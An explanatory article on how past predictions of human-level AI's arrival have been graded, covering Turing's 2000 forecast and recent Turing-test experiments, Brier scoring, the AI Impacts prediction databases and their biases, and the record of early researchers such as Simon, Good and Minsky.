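# How past predictions of AI's arrival have been graded, and whether they follow the Maes–Garreau law

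## What is an AI timeline prediction, and how is one graded?

An AI timeline prediction is a statement of when human-level AI will arrive. It may give a single date, a range of years, or a set of probabilities, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Human-level AI means a machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a human's. Most older predictions give a date for that event, and few define it more precisely. People now call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term with many competing definitions. A prediction's horizon is the number of years from when it was made to the date it gives. For example, a 1970 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 1990 has a horizon of twenty years.

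AI timeline predictions go back to the first years of electronic computing, and researchers have been collecting them since about 2010. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database containing 95 of them. They distinguished timeline predictions from statements about the future of AI that can also be right or wrong but give no date, such as that cheap, easily copied human-level machines would cause mass unemployment, or that scanning a brain and simulating the scan would produce an AI.

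People grade old predictions to decide how much to trust new ones. Readers can rarely check the reasoning behind a new prediction of when AGI will arrive. If most earlier predictions of the same kind, or by the same kind of person, were wrong, that is a reason to trust the new one less.

Researchers can study past predictions in three ways, and the results are easy to confuse. They can tabulate the horizons, meaning how far ahead each predicted date was, and look for patterns, which requires only the texts. They can check whether the predictions came true, which also requires facts about the world and has to wait until the predicted date. They can score probabilities, if the forecasters stated any. Suppose someone wrote in 2020 that human-level AI would arrive by 2050. A researcher can put the thirty-year horizon in a table today, but can't check the prediction before 2050 unless the event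 comes early, and can never score it as a probability because the writer didn't state one. A table of horizons may show that people copy each other or favour round numbers, but it doesn't show how often their predictions were wrong.

### The steps of grading

A grader first extracts a claim that evidence could confirm or refute. Some predictions already state one clearly. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040 is harder to grade, because the grader has to read the paper closely to find out what would count as an Omega point. John Searle's Chinese Room argument, that running a program is not enough for understanding, is harder still. On some versions of it, even a machine that behaved exactly like a human would not refute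 the argument, so there may be nothing to check.

Extraction can unintentionally change a claim. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain self-referring sentence about its own logic. Armstrong and Sotala replace this with a milder claim, that self-reference will cause trouble in advanced AI and programmers will have to deal with it, partly because the milder claim is more likely to be true. That is sensible when looking for useful predictions in the literature, but grading Lucas on the milder claim would give him credit for something he did not say. Armstrong and Sotala do warn against weakening or strengthening an argument according to whether one likes it.

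Next, the grader decides what would count as success and by what date. Phrases like "about 2000" or "within a generation" are vague, and a grader who interprets them after the date has passed already knows which verdict each reading would give. Then someone chooses the assessors, who judge whether the prediction came true. The predictor, a critic or a panel of strangers can do this, and they may well disagree. The assessors' ruling under the stated criteria is called the resolution. If there are many predictions, the last step is to aggregate the rulings, which means deciding whether a near miss earns partial credit and whether several easy successes should outweigh one large failure.

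### Turing's prediction for the year 2000

The British mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest timeline predictions, and one of the easiest to grade. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and has to say which is which. In his first version, the players are a man and a woman. The man tries to pass for the woman, and a machine then takes his place. In the version that became standard, the Turing test, one player is a machine and the other a human, and the interrogator has to identify the human.

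Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game well. By this he meant that an average interrogator who had questioned the players for five minutes would tell them apart correctly no more than 70% of the time. The machine therefore had to fool the interrogator in only three games in ten, fewer than the five in ten expected if the interrogator guessed at random.

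Turing's storage figure of 10⁹ binary digits is about 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer he was using held about 165,000 binary digits. Estimates of the brain's capacity at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing leaned to the low end and thought that only a very small part of that capacity was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the program in fifty years, which does come to roughly 10⁹ digits. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting for the end of the century and doing the experiment.

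Even this claim is easy to extract incorrectly. Armstrong and Sotala describe it once as a 30% pass rate by 2000, which is what Turing wrote, and elsewhere as an AI passing the Turing test by 2000, which is a much stronger claim. Turing's question about the game was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine playing as with a man. The five minutes and the 70% are part of his forecast, not of that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes the same distinction and treats both numbers as adjustable settings of the test.

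In early 2000 Dartmouth College hosted the Loebner contest, an annual competition for programs that try to pass as human, at a conference on Turing's predictions. *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), a report in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, says the judges were right 91% of the time after five minutes and 93% after fifteen. The philosopher James Moor, who coordinated the event, expected it to be "a long, long time" before any program fooled someone for five minutes. In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, Moor (2001) judged the 70% prediction disconfirmed, citing the contest and the lack of any serious competitor expected soon. The judges ranked ten contestants, six programs and four people, from most to least human, which differs somewhat from Turing's game, but their 91% accuracy was well above the 70% he predicted.

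A lenient assessor could have judged Turing's forecast correct in 1991, nine years early, when a program called PC Therapist fooled half the judges in a competition. Cleverbot did better in a 2011 demonstration, and in 2014 Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of its judges, which led to claims that it had passed the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discounts all three results because the trials were very small. Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator, and a handful of judges on one day cannot show what such a person would do.

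Larger trials came in 2025. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which was the human. Some language models got only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives their results as Turing's measure, the share of games in which the interrogator was right.

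| System | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 74% | 53% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83% | 75% |

When the two newer models were given a persona, both online workers and undergraduates identified them correctly less than 70% of the time, the threshold Turing had set. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 with a persona for the human in 73% of games overall, much more often than they chose the actual human. Without a persona, the two models met Turing's threshold among online workers and narrowly missed it among undergraduates.

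The ELIZA row makes Turing's forecast harder to grade. Among online workers, this 1960s program missed his figure by three points, and 73 games are too few to tell 73% from 70%. So his threshold was fairly easy to reach, and whether a program reaches it depends a good deal on who counts as the average interrogator. If ordinary people had replaced the contest judges, the programs of 2000 might have come closer to 70% than the Loebner result suggests.

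Longer conversations have not helped judges spot the machine. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with a fifteen-minute limit, using Llama and the newer GPT-5, and models passed at that length too, according to UC San Diego's summary, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit, in games of 30 to 100 minutes. They had predicted that Finnish judges would spot the machine, but the judges got 17 of 36 final verdicts right, with three undecided. The sample is small, but judges with a true accuracy of 70% would rarely score that low.

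The event Turing predicted happened, but later than he expected. A grader who checked in 2000 would mark the prediction a plain failure. One who measures the error in years would find it about 25 years late on a horizon of fifty, which is a different mistake from predicting something that never happens. A very strict grader might still withhold credit, because Turing also specified the computer's memory. His figure was about 10⁹ binary digits, roughly what an ordinary desktop computer had in 2000. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up some 6,500 times as much, and nobody has shown that Turing's figure would be enough.

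Turing's forecast was about a game, so a grader can judge only whether machines did as well in that game as he predicted, not when human-level AI arrives. The interrogators in the 2025 experiments relied mostly on small talk, and the reasons they gave had more to do with style and conversational flow than with knowledge or reasoning. Bergen says in the UC San Diego summary that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

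In the same passage, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This prediction has a date but no threshold for judging whether it came true. The natural way to grade it would be an opinion survey, though Turing had opened his paper by calling it absurd to settle whether machines think by a Gallup poll.

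### Calibration and the Brier score

When a forecaster states probabilities, a grader can mark each prediction right or wrong and also measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone who gives each of ten events a 90% chance is well calibrated if nine of them happen and overconfident if only six do.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. If the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.9² = 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.6² = 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

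Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The overconfident forecaster above, who saw six of the ten events happen, scores (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Saying 60% every time would have scored 0.24.

Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose ten of twenty events happen. A forecaster who gives each event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another gives 90% to ten events, of which nine happen, and 10% to the other ten, of which one happens. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09, because these forecasts mostly separate the events that happen from those that don't.

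Turing's prediction cannot be given a Brier score, because he wrote that he believed it without giving a probability. If an assessor took "I believe" to mean 90%, his score for the year 2000 would be 0.81, but at 60% it would be 0.36, so the score would depend on a guess about his confidence. Calibration is even harder to measure, because it requires many resolved forecasts and human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once.

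## How were the databases of past AI predictions built?

Most claims about the record of AI timeline predictions, including the claim that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away, come from one spreadsheet. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it for the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature from 1950 onwards and recorded 257 predictions. Their definition of a prediction was broad enough to include the argument that computers can't think because they don't have bodies, an example Armstrong (2012) gives in *AI timeline predictions*. He could interpret only 95 of the 257 as giving a date for human-level AI.

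Cutting the sample from 257 predictions to 95 removed people who said AI was impossible, because they gave no date. Armstrong notes that people were very willing to say this in the early days of computing. More recent sceptics tend to say that AI will take a century or two, so they remain in the sample. Partly for this reason, none of the listed predictions made before the 1990s has a horizon longer than fifty years, while a fair number of later ones do. An average of the early dates includes only people who thought AI was possible, which makes the period look more optimistic than it was.

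### One year for each prediction

Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, which he called the median estimate. If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2030 and 2045" would become 2037. If the predictor named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's date. Some people had predicted when a machine slightly below human level, or far above it, would arrive. He left those dates unchanged because there were few of each kind, in about equal numbers.

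Few predictions were easy to convert to a single year. "Within thirty years", written in 2000, could mean 2015 if read as a range and represented by its midpoint, or 2030 if read as a deadline. "During this century", written the same year, could likewise mean 2050 or 2100. Armstrong read extracts from the original texts and decided case by case. He admitted to "somewhat arbitrary choices and judgement calls" and expected his decisions to contain some bias.

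Armstrong released the spreadsheet in *AI timeline prediction data* in August 2012, in versions with and without his estimates, so that others could check his choices. He asked readers to work from the version without them, set their rules in advance, and publish their results whether or not they agreed with his. The spreadsheet included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He no longer stood by that date, but he counted it as a non-expert prediction.

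Recording a prediction as a single year leaves out how sure the predictor was. Someone who gives a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150 gets the same entry, 2050, as someone who is certain of 2050. Nobody could calculate a Brier score from these entries, even for the few people who stated probabilities.

### The revision by AI Impacts

A few years later, the research project AI Impacts, where Katja Grace works, revised the spreadsheet and described the changes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* (2015). The team removed survey results that Wang and Potter had entered as single predictions, since the median of a survey is a different kind of evidence from one person's public statement. They also removed duplicates that had come in from two sources, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and repeat predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart. Leaving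 repeats in gives more weight to people who predict often. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) is mainly about a miscoded column that invalidated the paper's comparison of experts with laypeople, but it also names five people who appear more than once in the original spreadsheet: Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec.

A less obvious problem, which AI Impacts describes in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (2015), was that the spreadsheet included some predictions that AI would arrive by a given date but left out the opposing predictions. The entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The spreadsheet recorded Kurzweil as predicting AI by 2029 and recorded nothing for Kapor. Several other entries gave a horizon of exactly 70 years. They came from a group who had apparently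 been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later, or never. The spreadsheet included only those who chose "within 70 years", and the figure recorded for them was set by the question rather than by their own estimates.

The team deleted entries of this kind where they could not correct the bias, added some predictions they knew of, and fixed typing errors. They ended up with 65 entries. The deleted entries are still on a separate sheet, most with a reason for the deletion, so anyone who disagrees can put them back.

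AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single year with two. The minimum probable year, or minPY, is the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The maximum improbable year, or maxIY, is the latest year at which a statement implies that it is still less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives a maxIY of 2080 but no minPY, because the speaker has not said when AI is likely to arrive.

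The two methods differ most on loosely worded statements. Suppose one person says in 2000 that AI will come "in about 100 years" and another says "within about 100 years". Armstrong's method gives 2100 for the first. If he treats the second as a range from 2000 to 2100, it becomes 2050. That puts the predictions 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts' method gives both a minPY of 2100.

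AI Impacts points out that this method has its own weakness, because a minPY depends on which year the person happened to mention or was asked about. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minPY of 3000, though they may well expect it in 2050. The year at which a person puts the chance of AI at 50% is therefore no later than their minPY.

| Coding | Mean | Median |
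|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's single year, original list | 2040 | 2030 |
| Armstrong's single year, revised list | 2046 | 2030 |
| minPY, revised list | 2067 | 2037 |
| maxIY, revised list | 2067 | 2033 |

Cleaning up the list did not change Armstrong's median, and changing the coding rule moved it by only three to seven years. But AI Impacts calls its own means "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates dominate them. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, mentions one prediction, made in 2012, of AI in 3012. In a list of about sixty entries, that prediction alone raises the mean by around fifteen years.

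### Why people with early dates speak up more

Careful coding can't correct for predictions that nobody published. AI Impacts argues that early dates are more likely to be published than late ones, for several reasons. People tend to say what they think others don't already believe, and authors want their books and articles to surprise readers, which favours both very early and very late dates. Concern about AI favours only early dates, because someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more pressing reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a century, and a publisher has more reason to print it.

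The subject of a book can have the same effect. AI Impacts imagines ten authors writing about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will include it in their description of that year, and the others will leave it out. A researcher who collects predictions from the ten books will find only the early ones, even without making a mistake like the one that left out Kapor's side of the bet.

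Optimists may also be more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts 41 statements on the list made since 2000: 13 by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers, 6 by futurists and 6 by everyone else. The median date given by AGI researchers was about two decades earlier than the median given by other AI researchers. If people choose to work on AGI because they already think it is close, the list will lean early, possibly by decades, since AGI researchers made almost a third of the statements. But AGI researchers may also give earlier dates because they know more about the subject, and we can't tell from the list how much each explanation contributes.

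The database is a reasonable record of the dates people published, but a poor guide to what AI researchers as a group believed, because most of them never published a date and nobody knows what dates they would have given.

### Comparing statements with surveys

AI Impacts tried to measure the effect by comparing the statements with surveys of similar people. Survey participants don't need a surprising opinion to take part. They are usually anonymous, and most decide whether to answer before they see the question. If people with early dates are more likely to publish, surveys should give later dates than the statements do.

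AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) describes the surveys in the comparison, most of them small. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts in 2011 and 2012. Twenty-one people answered a poll at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on AGI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford polled 35 people at a 2011 conference on the impacts of AGI. The futurist Bruce Klein ran an online poll in 2007, and participants at the AI@50 conference answered a poll in 2006. Bainbridge's 2005 survey had 26 participants, few of whom worked on AI. They had contributed to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. The table compares the surveys' median minPYs.

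| Survey | Survey date | Date in public statements, and by whom | How the survey differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 (other people) | 23 years later |
| Kruel's AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 (AI researchers) | 11 years later |
| AGI-09 | 2040 | 2033 (AGI researchers) | 7 years later |
| Kruel's AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 (AGI researchers) | 2 years earlier |
| AI@50 | 2056 | 2051–2062 (AI researchers and other people) | within the range |
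| FHI | 2050 | 2033–2062 (AGI researchers and other people) | within the range |
| Klein | 2050 | 2030–2062 (futurists and other people) | within the range |

AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates on the order of a decade later than public statements do, and that publication bias makes the median public statement too early by less than a decade. In a separate note, it put the difference between surveys and statements at zero to two decades and called the comparison rough and non-rigorous.

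The comparison is rougher than it looks in the table because the two Kruel rows cover overlapping groups of people. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), 27 of Kruel's interviewees are also in the list of statements, including 10 AGI researchers and 13 other AI researchers. Since 2000, the list has only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. Most of the researchers' statements labelled public in the table are therefore answers to an interviewer who approached them. This also affects the AGI-09 row, and it probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because people who answer an interviewer have less need of a striking opinion than people who write a book.

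The AI@50 figure of 2056 is only a lower limit. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41% of respondents chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". The median answer was therefore later than 2056 by an unknown amount, and could lie well outside the range in the table. Nobody recorded how many people answered, and many of them were probably students. Klein's poll had 888 responses, but AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* (2014) describes the respondents only as "friends" of some unspecified kind.

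The largest difference, in the Bainbridge row, depends on the median for statements by "other" people, which AI Impacts gives in two versions. The comparison uses 2062, but elsewhere AI Impacts gives 2101 for that group's statements since 2000, of which there are only six. With 2101, the date predicted by Bainbridge's participants would be 16 years earlier than the date in the public statements instead of 23 years later.

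Kaj Sotala had made a similar comparison in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (Sotala and Armstrong, 2013), using a poll from the early 1970s. Donald Michie had asked 63 people working in or near AI when machines would reach adult human level, and 26 said it would take more than fifty years, a much larger share than in the database. AI Impacts objected that most of the database comes from recent decades, so the comparison mixes two periods. The early statements in the database are, if anything, more optimistic than the later ones, so comparing the poll with only those would probably have shown a larger gap, though based on very few statements.

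There are good reasons to expect public statements to give earlier dates than surveys, and most of these comparisons fit that expectation. The estimated gap of about a decade is much less certain, because it comes from seven rows, and perhaps one or two of them make the intended comparison. The method also can't detect whether optimists are more likely to enter the field, because about 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. Surveys and statements therefore share that bias, and it cancels out of the difference between them.

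Surveys also miss people who don't want to answer. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, quote the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, who refused to fill in their questionnaire because he considered it biased and "a waste of time". They picked 28 people at random who had not replied and pressed them by personal email, and three answered. None of the three gave a date later than both the mean and the median of their group, which is mildly reassuring, but the other 25 never replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and could check whether some groups responded more than others, because they knew whom they had invited. Someone who collects published statements has no such list, so they can't make the same check.

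Collecting more predictions doesn't solve the problem either. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites AI Impacts' count of around 1,300 public predictions as of 2018. The surveys AI Impacts lists up to 2013 have about that many respondents in total, and more than two-thirds of those respondents are Klein's friends.

### Different events under one name

Even if the list were perfectly representative, its dates would refer to different things, as Grace pointed out in 2015. The spreadsheet puts all the dates predicted for human-level AI in one column, but some people use the term to mean a nearly perfect copy of a human, others mean software that can do a job more cheaply than a person, and some require consciousness.

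Later surveys show how much the definition can matter. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare two questions from the 2023 survey. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour it was 2116, 69 years later, although a machine that can do every task might seem able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues add that even with the same definition, different wording can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, which is more than AI Impacts' estimate of publication bias.

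Both problems affect newer collections. In 2025 the blogger jessicata, in *2025 in ai predictions*, gathered what she called a convenience sample of predictions, many of which were that AI would have very large effects by 2030. She noted that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought AGI would probably arrive during the US presidential term that ends in January 2029.

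Surveyed experts give later dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying in public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the same panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. This is about twenty years later than Altman's date, but the gap doesn't measure publication bias, because company leaders differ from the panel in their knowledge and commercial interests.

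The panel's date would also be hard to enter in Armstrong's spreadsheet. The panel forecast when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, defined as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. A forecaster with exactly those numbers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. Armstrong's rule uses the year when the chance reaches 50%, which would be later than 2050.

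## Were early AI researchers as wrong as their famous quotations suggest?

People who argue that AI researchers are always too optimistic usually quote predictions from the field's first fifteen years. One of the earliest came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs. They predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". The other famous predictions came from Simon alone, the British mathematician I. J. Good, and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory.

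| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Programs still played below master level; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not true in 1980, and still not true of much manual work |
| Good, 1962: machines will design better machines and science will advance explosively | 1978 | No such machine by 1978 |
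| Good, 1965: an "ultraintelligent machine" is more likely than not | 2000 | No such machine by 2000 |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | 1992–1997 | Not solved by then |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed): a machine will have average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | No such machine by 1978 |

None of these events happened on time. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts in a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thinks the optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate what some of the famous predictions claimed.

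### The predictions in context

Simon presented the chess prediction at a banquet in November 1957, so its ten-year deadline was 1967. In 1968 the strongest programs were still well below master level, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Simon and Newell had added the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition", but the programs of 1967 would have lost under any rules. The condition could excuse them only on a technicality, which is that Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov and not the title itself.

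The paper contained three more ten-year predictions. One was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". Another, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in a chapter on Simon, was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Both are harder to grade than the chess prediction, because critics disagree about music and a generous assessor could count almost any theory that compares the mind to a computer towards the second. Gigerenzer and Goldstein add that psychologists and mathematicians criticised the talk heavily, so it was hardly the consensus.

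Simon also told his audience that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. He gave no date for this. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the passage and remarks on the extreme changes that Simon and Newell expected within about ten years. The ten-year limit applied only to their four specific predictions, but readers can easily attach it to the broader claim and conclude that Simon and Newell predicted human-level AI by 1967.

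Simon's other famous prediction was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, so its deadline was 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same paragraph Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

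That seems too generous. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so even if machines could do every job better than people, it could still be efficient to give people the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest. In context, Simon's economic forecast is milder because he expected people to go on doing some work, but he still predicted that machines would be able to do any of it.

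Good's predictions changed over time. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years, if people managed it within a century at all. In 1962 he predicted that machines would be designing better machines by 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. If the 1962 and 1970 predictions refer to roughly the same event, his predicted date moved sixteen years later in eight years.

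Good predicted in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". No machine met that definition in 2000, and none does now, since it covers every intellectual activity. But he only gave a probability of more than 50%, so calculating his Brier score, like Turing's, would require guessing how confident he was.

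Minsky was more confident, writing in 1967 that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was plainly wrong. The prediction would be harder to grade today, because language models can now handle work in many of those compartments, and a lenient assessor might call it right but some thirty years late. In 1961 Minsky had been more careful, writing that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, which no outcome could have proved wrong because he wrote "may".

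The most extreme prediction is also the least trustworthy quotation. In a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would reach genius level a few months later. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser notes that Darrach also made errors anyone can check, such as misspelling the robot's name throughout, calling Alan Turing "Ronald", and describing Shakey as fit to explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

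This doesn't prove that Minsky said nothing like it. He later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years. McCarthy was indeed giving a range of five to 500 years by April 1972. But Minsky's recollection is weak evidence too, and three years before the article he had written that a generation would be enough. A grader should leave out the 1970 prediction because nobody knows whether Minsky made it.

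### What other researchers expected

Prominent colleagues disagreed with Simon, Good and Minsky. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a computer already in use, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications give no date.

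The first known survey is the 1972 poll that Sotala compared with the database. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) described the participants as 67 British and American computer scientists. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected machines to reach adult human level within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

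Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, argues from this poll that the field had become cautious quite early. The median answer was fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years typical of surveys taken since 2005. She concedes that the poll seems to have offered only five answers, with none between twenty and fifty years, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up. Even if the people who chose fifty years held views spread evenly between twenty and fifty, the median would still be about 42 years.

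When Grace wrote, almost three-quarters of the respondents could still have been right. The fifty years ended in 2022. Of the 63 people who answered, the 26 who said more than fifty years were right, and the other 37 were too early. Most of the field was therefore too optimistic, though by much less than Simon or Minsky. The 26 correct answers were not very precise, since "more than fifty years" covers every date after 2022.

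The poll has other weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that Michie said almost nothing about the method and may not have run the poll himself. The poll also came at the end of the optimistic period, when respondents had seen sixteen years of slow progress since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. They might have given much earlier dates in 1960.

Researchers could also have reasons to sound cautious. That same year, Michie, McCarthy and others met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Powell (2023) argues that participants were disingenuous when they claimed it was too early to speculate about how their work would affect society. Researchers probably had less reason to play down their expectations in a poll about dates than at a conference about their responsibilities.

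The published predictions differ considerably from the poll. In AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, all six pre-1980 statements in the cleaned database have horizons shorter than the database's median of thirty years. If early and late predictions came from the same distribution, each early one would have a one-in-two chance of falling below the median, and the chance that all six did would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

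This calculation treats the six statements as independent, which is doubtful for such a small circle. Minsky wrote in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his optimism. The database is also missing more of the early sceptics than of the later ones. Still, the early researchers who published dates were probably more optimistic than those who published later. Michie's poll is the better guide to what the field thought by 1972, because it covered about ten times as many people, most of whom presumably published no date.

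The optimism didn't return in the same form during the next boom. In the early 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. The database contains only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, and their predictions had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about commercial products. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where senior figures warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster.

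### The Dartmouth proposal and Hubert Dreyfus

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines how some early predictions would have looked to a careful reader at the time. One was the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, by McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and the IBM computer designer Nathaniel Rochester. The four proposed that ten people spend two months trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in one summer.

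Armstrong and colleagues find much to admire in the proposal. Its authors broke the problem into parts, knew that exhaustive search was inefficient, and saw that informal language differs from formal language. They also had practical experience with computers and had solved hard problems before by starting with simple models. Computers were already doing calculations that had once required highly skilled people, and nobody yet had good evidence that understanding an English sentence would be harder. Armstrong and colleagues mainly fault the authors for not expressing more uncertainty. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, so expecting intelligence from such machines meant assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

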